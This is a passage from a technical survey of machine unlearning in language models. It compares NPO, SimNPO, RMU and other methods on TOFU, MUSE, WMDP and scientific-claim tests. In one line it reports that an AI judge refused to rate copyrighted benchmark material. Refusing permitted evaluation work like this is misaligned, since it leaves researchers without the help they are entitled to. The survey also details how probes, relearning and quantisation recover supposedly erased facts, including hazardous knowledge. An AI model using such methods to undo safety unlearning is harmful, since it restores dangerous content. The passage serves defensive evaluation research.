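The conversion is rough because some of these scores are averages over several runs. Still, all four gaps are below the roughly 0.10 at which a method fails the test on this split, and they differ by about three questions in a hundred. Scores on the smaller splits are more volatile. Fan and colleagues report 0.79 for NPO on the 5% split, which corresponds to a gap of about 13 of its 200 questions. A gap seven or eight questions larger would lower the score to about 0.24.

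Untuned baselines cause larger conflicts. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) compared their method, *BLADE*, with seven others on the same model and split as Dorna and colleagues. SimNPO came sixth of the eight. After SimNPO training, the model still gave the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.842, compared with 0.116 for the retrained model, so it had barely forgotten anything. This is probably because Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran SimNPO at a single setting, with a β of 0.7 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas Dorna and colleagues had searched β values of 3.5 and 4.5 and learning rates up to five times higher. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did adjust BLADE's learning rate and its limit on retain-set damage to each benchmark.

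One overall score used on TOFU is the harmonic mean of model utility, one minus the answer's probability, and one minus the word overlap between the answer and the model's reply. BLADE scored 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677. On this score too, a method can beat the retrained model by forgetting more than retraining would.

### Wording and knowledge in news articles

TOFU's forget set consists of questions and answers, so a model trains on something very close to the test. On MUSE's News task, a method trains on the text of news articles, and the benchmark then scores verbatim recall separately from knowledge of the content, which it tests with questions. Fan and colleagues, who developed SimNPO, report these results for Llama-2-7B:

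| | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO pushed verbatim recall far below the retrained model's level but removed only 6 of the 29.6 points by which the original model's knowledge exceeded the retrained model's. The model lost more than that, almost 17 points, on the articles it was supposed to keep. SimNPO removed about 18 points of the unwanted knowledge and lost about 15 points on the retained articles.

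A rough calculation shows how wording can disappear much faster than knowledge. Suppose a model predicts each token of a memorised passage correctly with probability 0.99. It will reproduce 50 tokens without a mistake about 61% of the time. If unlearning lowers that probability to 0.95, the model will reproduce the 50 tokens only 8% of the time, but it will still get a three-token answer right 86% of the time. MUSE scores count partial overlap, so the real effect is less extreme, but a loss on long passages can still fall substantially before the model has to lose any fact in them.

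The benchmark's privacy measure is zero for the retrained model, negative if the forgotten text still looks like training data, and positive if the text looks less familiar than it should. NPO scored 108.9 and SimNPO 72.9. The NPO model had therefore forgotten too much of the articles' text and too little of their content, and testing only one of these would have given the wrong impression.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the same task with different settings, and the ranking of NPO and SimNPO reversed. Verbatim recall was 27.4 with NPO and 54.2 with SimNPO, so SimNPO again had almost no effect with the default settings. Knowledge of the forgotten articles was 51.7 with NPO and 62.8 with SimNPO, compared with 32.4 for the retrained model. In both papers, the two methods leave much more knowledge of the articles than retraining does.

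On MUSE's other task, the Harry Potter books, Fan and colleagues found the opposite problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model ICLM-7B, NPO and SimNPO both reduced verbatim recall and knowledge of the books to zero, whereas the retrained model scored 14.3 for recall and 28.9 for knowledge. Knowledge of the retained material fell from 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO and to 48.3 with SimNPO.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues offer a possible reason why the news task is harder. Its forget and retain sets are both BBC articles and use nearly the same vocabulary. On a standard measure of similarity in word use, where 1 means identical, the two sets score 0.957 for the news task and 0.391 for the books task. Penalising a news passage is therefore more likely to affect words that the model has to use elsewhere. The link between shared vocabulary and difficulty is a correlation across a handful of benchmarks, which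 also differ in size and subject.

### Language models as judges

Word overlap misses replies that reveal a fact in different words, so Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate the replies from 0 to 2. It rated how much forgotten information the replies revealed and, for the retain set, how correct and how fluent they were. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, with the first reversed so that revealing less scores higher.

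On TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter model, BLADE scored between 0.919 and 0.929 on the three splits. The strongest rival, PDU, which also treats damage to the retain set as a constraint, scored between 0.746 and 0.906. The judge's rankings mostly matched those from the ordinary metrics, so the rankings in that paper do not depend on word overlap alone. On the news task, PDU ranked ahead of BLADE by both measures.

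The sizes of the scores depend on it much more. One experiment on the Harry Potter books replaced BLADE's forget loss with NPO's and kept everything else. The resulting model still had a verbatim recall of 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it had forgotten almost none of the text. Its ordinary overall score was 0.009, as expected. The judge's overall score was 0.495, because its leakage rating averaged 1.44 out of 2 and the replies about retained material were good. A model that has forgotten almost nothing can therefore get a judge score near 0.5.

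The judge also rated fluency only on the retain set, which favours BLADE. BLADE trains the model to be uncertain about every token of the forget set, up to 70% of the maximum possible entropy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is as uncertain as choosing among about 3,800 equally likely tokens. A retrained model would be far less uncertain about an ordinary word like "the". If BLADE's replies about the forgotten authors were nonsense, neither the judge's score nor the ordinary score would reflect it. Mekala and colleagues found NPO's incoherent text by having their judge rate replies about the forgotten authors.

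Claude Opus 4.7 refused to rate copyrighted material in one of the benchmarks, so the researchers had to use the older Opus 4.6 as the judge there, and scores from two different judges are not strictly comparable.

In Yüce and colleagues' judge-based comparison, SimNPO made models forget more than NPO did. Together with the other results, this makes SimNPO the safer choice if the developer tunes it.

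### Scientific claims

The benchmarks about news articles and invented authors teach the model the material shortly before unlearning it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) instead worked with knowledge from pretraining. Scientists sometimes retract or correct a finding after a model has learned it, and a developer may then want to remove the claim from the model.

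The researchers took claims from computer science papers, medical papers and papers retracted after 2024, all in Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each claim into eight questions, covering multiple choice, true or false, filling in a blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The researchers checked the questions against OLMo's answers and discarded claims with too few valid question types. They then split each claim's questions into two sets, trained the model to forget one set and tested it on both. If the model has forgotten the claim itself, its accuracy should fall on both sets.

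They had no method of their own to promote. These are the results for NPO with a retain loss on OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B, as percentages of exactly correct answers before and after:

| | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | 94.2 → 81.5 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 58.8 → 58.3 |
| OLMo, medicine | 78.6 → 67.4 | 66.0 → 68.1 | 58.8 → 59.5 |
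| OLMo, retracted papers | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
| Llama, computer science | 93.7 → 70.3 | 77.6 → 86.4 | 64.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama, medicine | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted papers | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

In the first four rows, forgetting was mostly limited to the questions that the model had trained on. Llama's score on the other computer science questions even rose by almost 9 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns but leave the claims in place. Gradient ascent with a retain loss gave similar results.

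The collapse in accuracy on both sets in the last two rows is not good evidence that the model lost the claims. Random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions and half of true-or-false questions right, so 12.8% is too low to be explained by ignorance alone. When Paul and colleagues used the second set of retracted-paper questions for unlearning, accuracy on it fell to 1.8%. A model that scores this low is either avoiding the right answers or no longer answering in the expected form.

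General knowledge declined too, with MMLU falling by 17 points in the medical run. Yet Llama's accuracy on both retain sets rose after that run, from 82.7% to 94.5% on other questions about the same papers and from 63.3% to 70.2% on questions about papers that these cite. The retain loss had probably taught the model to answer questions of this kind, so a developer who checked only the retain sets would have recorded an improvement.

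## Testing whether the knowledge remains inside the model

Researchers examine a model's hidden states to find out whether it still contains an answer that it no longer gives. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer as it predicts the next token from the prompt.

### Why training on outputs can be shallow

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. At each position in the text, a layer reads the current hidden state and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, an output matrix W turns the final hidden state R into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

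logits = W × R + b

The forget losses used in relabelling and preference optimisation depend only on the model's output probabilities, so any change to the weights that lowers the old answer's probability is enough. Training could remove an author's year of birth from the middle layers, or leave it there and change only the final steps that turn it into a word.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves that the second outcome is possible. Suppose that one direction v in the hidden state encodes the year of birth, with larger values for later years, and that moving along v adds the same amount to every logit. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the value along v does not affect the model's replies, but anyone who reads the hidden state can recover the year.

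The theorem puts limits on both quantities. Let μ be the average value along v for a given fact, τ² the variance of random noise around it, and ε the most that a unit step along v changes any logit, after subtracting the shift common to all of them. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise,

information about the fact in the hidden state ≥ ½ × ln(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

information about the fact in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

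N(μ) is the entropy power, a measure of how widely μ spreads across facts. The first limit depends on the layers below the output matrix, while the second shrinks to zero with ε. The output can therefore lose all information about a fact that the hidden state still encodes. The theorem does not show that unlearning methods produce this result.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a small network to show how suppression can arise in training. The network's ReLU units output zero for any negative input. Training can push a feature's score below zero, so the unit outputs zero even though the score before the ReLU still distinguishes inputs with the feature from those without it. Restoring only the unit's bias from a saved checkpoint partly exposed the feature again. If training could also change the network's internal representation, the same restoration could fail. How shallow the suppression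 is therefore depends partly on which weights training can change, though the experiment does not establish that language models behave the same way.

More direct evidence comes from TOFU. One of its questions asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gave unlearned models the opening of the answer, leaving out only the name. The models then produced the forgotten keyword about 90% of the time, more often than when given the question alone. A model could hardly guess an invented name that often, so standard unlearning had mainly suppressed the opening words of the answer.

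### Restoring parts of the original model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to find where in the network unlearning acts. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP, a small network applied at each position, supplies much of the factual knowledge. The MLP's output is a weighted sum:

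MLP output = m₁ × v₁ + m₂ × v₂ + m₃ × v₃ + …

The value vectors v are weights that stay the same for every input, and each makes certain tokens more likely. The coefficients m depend on the input and set how strongly each vector contributes. If one vector makes "Hogwarts" more likely, a model could stop producing the word because training changed the vector or because the vector's coefficient is now close to zero.

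Hong and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each, including Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They used DPO and, separately, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and trained on 6,000 passages about each concept from pretraining corpora. They then restored one component at a time to its original state, five consecutive layers at once, and measured

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original logits after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

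averaged over the next 30 tokens of the replies to ten questions about each concept. A value of 1 means that the original predictions came back completely.

| Component restored | Highest recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs | above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and MLP coefficients | above 0.9 |

In a stricter version that held the other components fixed, attention recovered only about 0.08 on Llama and 0.2 on OLMo, while the coefficients still recovered 0.8 or more. Attention had therefore helped mainly by correcting the coefficients in later layers. The output matrix hardly changed during unlearning (cosine similarity above 0.999), so most of the suppression probably happens in the late layers just before it.

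Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how the model retrieves stored knowledge but leave the knowledge itself intact. The coefficient result supports the claim that the knowledge remains, because the unlearned model's own value vectors still gave nearly the original output when combined with the original coefficients. But those coefficients came from a model that could produce the answer, so restoring them just before the output might bring the answer back even in a model that had lost it. Hong and colleagues did not run the same test on a retrained model. The experiment therefore does not show that the unlearned model could still retrieve the answer by itself.

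A change in retrieval would also explain some of the damage to other knowledge. When Hong and colleagues ran DPO, two versions of NPO, and gradient ascent with a KL penalty for several passes, the model's replies to unrelated questions drifted from its original replies, along with its replies about the target.

### Three ways to read a hidden state

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question, from another model's hidden states. If it succeeds on examples it did not train on, the hidden states contain usable information. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fitted a linear classifier to models' hidden states for several memorised texts. In every model they tested, the classifier also recognised memorised texts not used in its training.

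Both high and low probe scores are hard to interpret. A simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form, and a powerful one can learn the answers during its own training instead of finding them in the model. Rupa and Andy trained models to defeat their probe, and they warn that this can reverse the probe's predictions without removing the information behind them. A yes-or-no probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so a score far below chance does not show that the knowledge was erased.

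The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last, and shows which tokens score highest. But this matrix fits only the final layer's encoding. If unlearning rotates the hidden states in the middle layers, the logit lens can return meaningless tokens even though the later layers can still use the information in those states.

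Activation patching tests whether the original model's later layers can still use the unlearned model's hidden states to predict a fact. The experimenter runs both models on the same text, copies a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original at a chosen layer, and lets the original finish the computation. If the original can no longer predict the fact, the copied state has lost something the original needed. The method requires access to both models, and it measures what the original model can use, which may differ from what an attacker could extract by other means.

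### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues based their Unlearning Depth Score on activation patching. Unlike Hong and colleagues, they patch hidden states from the unlearned model into the original, so the patched information comes from the model under test. They also compare against a retrained model, which Hong and colleagues did not do.

For each forget-set question, the text given to the models includes the true answer up to the point where the fact would appear, for instance "predominantly writes in the genre of". Computing the score then takes four steps.

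1. At one layer, replace the original model's hidden states with the retrained model's, at the positions that predict the fact's tokens. Record how far the average log-probability of those tokens drops. Call this drop D_ret. Repeat for every layer.
2. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states to get D_unl.
3. Keep the layers where D_ret is above 0.05, since a smaller drop is mostly noise. For each of them, calculate the erasure ratio D_unl / D_ret, and set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1.
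4. Average the ratios, weighting each layer by its D_ret:

depth = Σ (D_ret × erasure ratio) / Σ D_ret

A depth of 0 means that the original model can still fully recover the fact from the unlearned model's hidden states, and a depth of 1 means that it can recover no more from them than from the retrained model's. The unlearned model's score is the average depth over all questions.

Lee and colleagues examine an IdkDPO model that was supposed to forget that an author writes historical fiction. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and the published figures cover the odd-numbered ones. The logit-lens drops compare the results of applying the output matrix to each model's hidden states.

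| Layer | Patching: D_ret | Patching: D_unl | Patching: ratio | Logit lens: D_ret | Logit lens: D_unl | Logit lens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

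For patching, the weighted sum of the ratios is 0.862 and the D_ret values add up to 4.249, which gives a depth of 0.20. The published score, which uses all layers, is 0.21. The same calculation for the logit lens gives 0.76 from these rows and 0.80 from all layers, so the logit lens suggests that most of the fact is gone.

The logit lens figures are suspicious even without the patching results. At layer 13, the unlearned model appears to contain much less of the knowledge than a model that never learned the fact (a drop of 2.465 against 0.926), yet most of it is back two layers later. A rotated representation explains this better than erasure does. The logit lens and patching agree exactly at layer 15 because no later layers remain to process the representation.

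The last row also shows that this fact was barely hidden. After the final layer is patched, only the output step remains, so the drop of 0.436 is close to the fall in the unlearned model's own predictions. Each token of "historical fiction" kept about 65% of its original probability, compared with 18% in the retrained model. Once the text supplies the start of the true answer, the IdkDPO model predicts the rest much as it did before unlearning. Its training made a refusal more likely at the start of a reply, and the test begins after that point.

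To check the scale, Lee and colleagues scored models trained without part of the forget set. A Llama 1B model that had never seen 10% of the set scored 0.153, and one that had never seen half scored 0.496. The corresponding Llama 8B scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The scale therefore works roughly as intended, but a score near 0.5 can mean either that half the facts are gone and the rest intact or that every fact is half erased.

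### Depth by method

The depths below come from the runs that Lee and colleagues used to rank the eight methods on TOFU's 10% split. They did not use depth to choose those runs.

| Method | Depth |
|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| IdkDPO | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |

These figures support the claim that IdkNLL, whose loss does not include the old answer, only hides knowledge, but they do not support that claim for every fine-tuning method. The preference methods, which all penalise the old answer, moved more than halfway to the retrained model's level. AltPO passed 0.77, the cut-off that best separated models trained on the facts from models that were not, even though Lee and colleagues gave it only one invented alternative per question instead of the usual five.

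AltPO probably does better than IdkDPO partly because its training acts mainly on the words that state the fact, and the depth score measures those same words.

The average hides how much depth varies between questions. In one IdkNLL model with an overall depth of 0.08, the scores by type were:

| Type of answer | Questions | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.62 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.03 |
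| Book or title | 88 | 0.04 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.05 |
| Description | 162 | 0.04 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes", so training on it reaches the layers that hold the answer, whereas it has no relation in meaning to a name or a title. A simpler explanation is where the test measures the answer. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, so the test measures it exactly where training taught the model to begin a refusal. For the other types, the text normally includes the start of the true answer, so the model is already past that position. The figures do not show which explanation is right, but a test on yes-or-no questions alone would clearly exaggerate how much IdkNLL erases.

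Training settings matter about as much as the choice between preference methods. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the score for choosing runs, the selected NPO run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, still with ten passes over the forget set. This run's depth was 0.199 higher, which raises NPO from 0.62 to about 0.82, level with AltPO. The selected AltPO run used ten passes instead of five, but its depth was only 0.016 higher. By the original score, the new NPO run was no better than the old one, so a developer who doesn't measure depth would have no reason to choose it.

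A high depth score does not guarantee a good result either. UNDIAL has the highest depth in the table, but its privacy score against membership inference attacks was only 0.09. Because ratios stop at 1, a model with badly damaged internal states can get the same depth score as one that matches the retrained model. Lee and colleagues recommend checking general ability alongside depth. They have tested the score only on TOFU, where the facts are short and the model learned them recently.

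A developer without a retrained model can skip the first step and average D_unl over all layers and questions. Across Lee and colleagues' 150 unlearned models, this average gave almost the same ranking as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). The average is therefore good enough for choosing between runs, but it doesn't show how close any run is to complete erasure.

### Recovering whole answers from hidden states

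*Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a probe at each layer to write out the answer in full, instead of using a linear probe that only chooses among four options. The simpler probe can fail because unlearning has disturbed the ranking of a few tokens.

Each probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. It trains on 80% of the forget-set questions, learning to predict the tokens of the true answer from that layer's hidden states while the rest of the model stays frozen. The researchers then have it answer the remaining 20% and compare the result with the model's ordinary replies. They tested three benchmarks:

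| Benchmark and model | Methods | What the probes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | More true answers than the ordinary replies contained, for almost all methods |
| MUSE News, Llama-2-7B | Gradient ascent with retain loss, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Substantial verbatim text where ordinary replies had almost none, and more factual knowledge in the last layers |
| WMDP biosecurity, Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent with retain loss, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Substantial hazardous content, although a judge model found almost none in the ordinary replies of the first three methods |

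SURE and SAM are methods designed to make unlearning harder to reverse. One question in the news task was when the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but the probes at layer 28 produced 2005 for both models.

RMU did best of the three methods on the usual multiple-choice biosecurity test, lowering accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked more than the other two when a probe generated free-form answers. This is a good reason not to rely on multiple-choice probes, even for a method that, like RMU, acts directly on hidden states.

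The probes probably overstate how much knowledge remains. A probe copied from Llama-2-7B's output matrix has about 131 million weights, enough to learn a good deal by itself. On TOFU, the probe trains on 320 question-and-answer pairs about only 20 authors, which may help it with the other 80 pairs. The researchers did not train the same probes on a retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the text they could also have recovered from a model with no knowledge of the forget set. They also did not test IdkNLL, IdkDPO or AltPO. The results show that hidden states can reveal more than replies do, but they don't contradict the finding that NPO and SimNPO erase part of the knowledge, because a partly erased fact can still be readable.

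Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains the model against such probes:

minimise (NPO loss) + α × (retain loss) − β × (average loss of the probes)

The probes, attached to four of the later layers, learn to extract the forgotten text as well as they can. The minus sign then pushes the model to change its hidden states so that even the trained probes fail. On TOFU's 10% split, the results were as follows, in percentages:

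| | Replies that imply the forgotten answer | Leakage over 64 sampled replies | Retain-set replies that imply the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 34.7 |

PARS leaked the least, but only slightly less than NPO. The paper's introduction describes perfect forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over repeated samples, but neither matches these results. On the news task, PARS had 80.6% leakage over repeated samples, compared with 90.9% for NPO, with almost no change in retained knowledge, and it also resisted relearning better.

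On a measure of the model's familiarity with the forget set, PARS scored −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The researchers count lower scores as better, but one this extreme suggests over-forgetting that a membership inference attack could detect. PARS also added about two hours to each training run and used 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

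*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* addresses a different suspected cause. According to the paper, some "cover layers" obstruct the gradient, so training on outputs does not reach the layers that hold the most harmful knowledge. The method estimates which layers those are, removes them, and re-inserts them into the original model so that the gradient can reach them.

### Combining erasure with refusal

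Erasing a fact leaves open what the model should say when someone asks about it. *Distinguishable Deletion* proposes a method called EUA that tries to remove the answer and then detect its absence, so that the model can refuse. It uses a quantity called free energy, calculated at each token from the logits:

energy = −ln(sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary)

A confident model usually has at least one very high logit, which makes the energy low. EUA trains the model to have high energy on the forget set and low energy on the retain set, while also using the usual cross-entropy loss on retained answers. The energy on forget-set tokens should be at least what the lower half of the original model's logits would give, and the energy on retain-set tokens should be no higher than what the upper half would give.

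When the model answers a question, the system averages the five highest token energies in the reply. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the two kinds of target, the system replaces the reply with a refusal that mentions the question. On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.2-3B, training completely separated the forget and retain sets. With the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more confidence, forget-set examples scored at most 15.6, retain-set examples scored at least 23.9, and the threshold was 20.6.

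These are the scores out of 10 on the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Forgetting | Retention | Quality of forget-set replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO with refusals | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| SimNPO | 7.23 | 7.00 | 3.51 |
| EUA | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

The last column favours EUA by design. The judge's instructions limit a relevant reply that doesn't refuse to 3 out of 10 for relevance, so a retrained model that guesses fluently would also score badly. The retention scores are more persuasive, because EUA scored almost the same as the original model while the other methods scored somewhat lower.

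Energy is a questionable measure of whether knowledge is present. Take three possible next words with logits of 10, 8 and 6. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the energy is about −10.1. Subtracting 12 from every logit raises the energy to about 1.9 without changing the probabilities. A model could meet the energy target this way, by moving its hidden states along a direction that shifts all logits equally. In the proof from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, this kind of direction can hide a fact. On Llama-3.2-3B, EUA did more than shift all logits equally, since the score for the probability of the forgotten answers fell to 0.003. But the energy and the answer probabilities both come from the logits, so they cannot show whether the earlier layers still encode the facts.

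## Testing whether the forgetting lasts

Reading a model's hidden states requires full access to the model, and the results are often open to dispute. A more practical test is to change something about the model or the question and see whether the old answers come back. Companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks and compress them to save memory, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do both.

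The fairest comparison is with a retrained model that has undergone the same change.

| Test | What changes | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | The weights, through brief further training | Old answers return faster than a retrained model learns them |
| Quantisation | The precision of the stored weights | Old answers return at lower precision |
| Rephrasing | The wording of the question | The model answers some wordings that a retrained model could not |
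| Other languages | The language of the question or of the unlearning data | The fact is still available in one of the languages |
| Inference | Nothing | The model still holds other facts that imply the forgotten one |

### Relearning

A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and then asks the forgotten questions again. What the result means depends on the training data.

If the data used for further training include part of the forget set, they supply some of the answers, and a model retrained without the forget set would learn those answers too. Suppose that this training raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 5% to 70%. If it raises the retrained model's accuracy from 5% to 68%, the forgetting has lasted. If the retrained model reaches only 20%, most of the unlearned model's gain came from knowledge it still had.

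Related facts don't contain the answers, but they can provide clues, so the control is still useful. Unrelated text contains neither answers nor clues, so if a hard-to-guess name or date returns after training on it, the model must have kept it. Some researchers similarly train on one part of the forget set and test on another, which works as long as the first part doesn't help a model guess the second.

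Fan and colleagues tested SimNPO and NPO by training the unlearned models on 40 of the 200 questions in TOFU's 5% forget set. Forget quality fell more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO did worst when the 40 questions were those with the shortest answers, which fits the argument that it does too little to unlearn short answers. But forget quality normally compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that hasn't had this extra training. The largest gap that passes on this split is about 0.14, and the 40 questions are 0.20 of the set, so even a perfectly unlearned model could fail after relearning those answers. The test supports ranking SimNPO above NPO, but it doesn't show how much either method had erased.

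Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained model and several unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B on the whole forget set of TOFU's 10% split, then plotted the increase in word overlap with the original answers. The overlap rose rapidly after gradient ascent, NPO and IdkDPO, and more slowly for the retrained model. Their own method, DareU, rewards replies that a classifier can't trace to the forgotten authors, and it resisted relearning better than those three methods.

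The plot shows gains from different starting points, which exaggerates how much IdkDPO recovers. Before relearning, the overlap was 0.03 for IdkDPO, 0.29 for NPO and 0.38 for the retrained model. IdkDPO could therefore gain 0.35 by replacing its refusals with guesses like the retrained model's, without recovering any facts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *PrivUn*. They taught Llama-3.2-3B contact details from the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 messages, and then made it unlearn a fifth of those details. A second experiment used 424 TOFU questions about the invented authors' birthplaces and dates of birth. The table shows the percentage of details that each model revealed when asked directly and after further fine-tuning. In the Enron experiment, this fine-tuning used 50 examples.

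| | Enron, direct | Enron, after fine-tuning | Passes over the 50 examples | TOFU, direct | TOFU, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5 | 60.6 | 3 | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 13.1 | 3 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 | 10 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 | 3 | 6.0 | 38.1 |
| IdkDPO | 0.0 | 66.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| IdkNLL | 16.7 | 67.7 | 3 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
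| RMU | 0.0 | 18.3 | 10 | – | – |

The 50 examples also raised the original model's Enron score from 14.5% to 60.6%, presumably because they taught it how to answer this kind of question. The retrained model reached 13.1%, perhaps because many company addresses follow a pattern based on the employee's name. The NPO model scored 56.8% after the same three passes, so unlearning had closed only about 8% of the gap between these two controls. On TOFU, NPO closed about 9% of the gap, IdkDPO 24%, IdkNLL 36% and gradient ascent 39%.

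The ten-pass Enron results have no matching control, so the 66.0% for IdkDPO is less informative. IdkNLL had not worked on the emails, since the model revealed slightly more after it than before. Chen and colleagues chose their settings to preserve utility, which probably favoured runs that forget little. They conclude that methods without a replacement answer, such as NPO, resist recovery better than methods with one, but in their TOFU results the NPO model recovered the most.

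RMU came close to the retrained model on the emails, but its score on questions about retained news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

Training on unrelated facts can also bring answers back. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 100 facts about five lesser-known historical topics, among them the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 200 general questions about subjects such as geography and sports. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2% to 51% after gradient ascent with a retain loss, and from 1% to 40% after training towards a fixed refusal, compared with 76% for the original model. The general questions contained none of the answers, so these models had kept much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. With RMU, accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%.

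NPO did no better when Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested it on forgotten facts that were not in the relearning data. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of hazardous-knowledge questions about cybersecurity, then fine-tuned it on four fifths of the set and tested it on the rest. NPO had cut accuracy from 57.6% to 23.9%, and relearning brought it back to 57.1%. They had no retrained control and report the highest average reached during a long run, so some of the rise may come from practice with the format, though it is hard to explain an almost complete return that way.

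### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A simple version rounds every weight w to a multiple of a step size Δ:

stored weight = Δ × round(w / Δ)

With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the steps are coarse. Suppose the step Δ is 0.01 and unlearning raises a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0316. Both values round to 0.03, so the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values and the step is about 0.0006. The weights then round to 0.0313 and 0.0319, so most of the change survives.

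Some small updates still have an effect after rounding. A change of 0.0004 moves a weight across a rounding boundary about 4% of the time, which changes the stored value by 0.01. The other 96% of weights are stored at the same values they would have had without unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning methods that include a retain loss or a similar constraint. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference. They attribute the failure to small learning rates and retain losses, which keep the weights close to their original values. The settings that protect a model's other knowledge can therefore also make the unlearning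 easy to undo. Their remedy, SURE, uses a large learning rate but updates only the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set.

Dorna and colleagues found a weaker effect on some metrics when they rounded their unlearned TOFU models. This may be partly because they had also tried higher learning rates than usual, and larger updates are more likely to survive rounding. A developer who plans to release a compressed model can check whether the forgetting lasts by rerunning the whole evaluation on that model.

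### Rephrased questions

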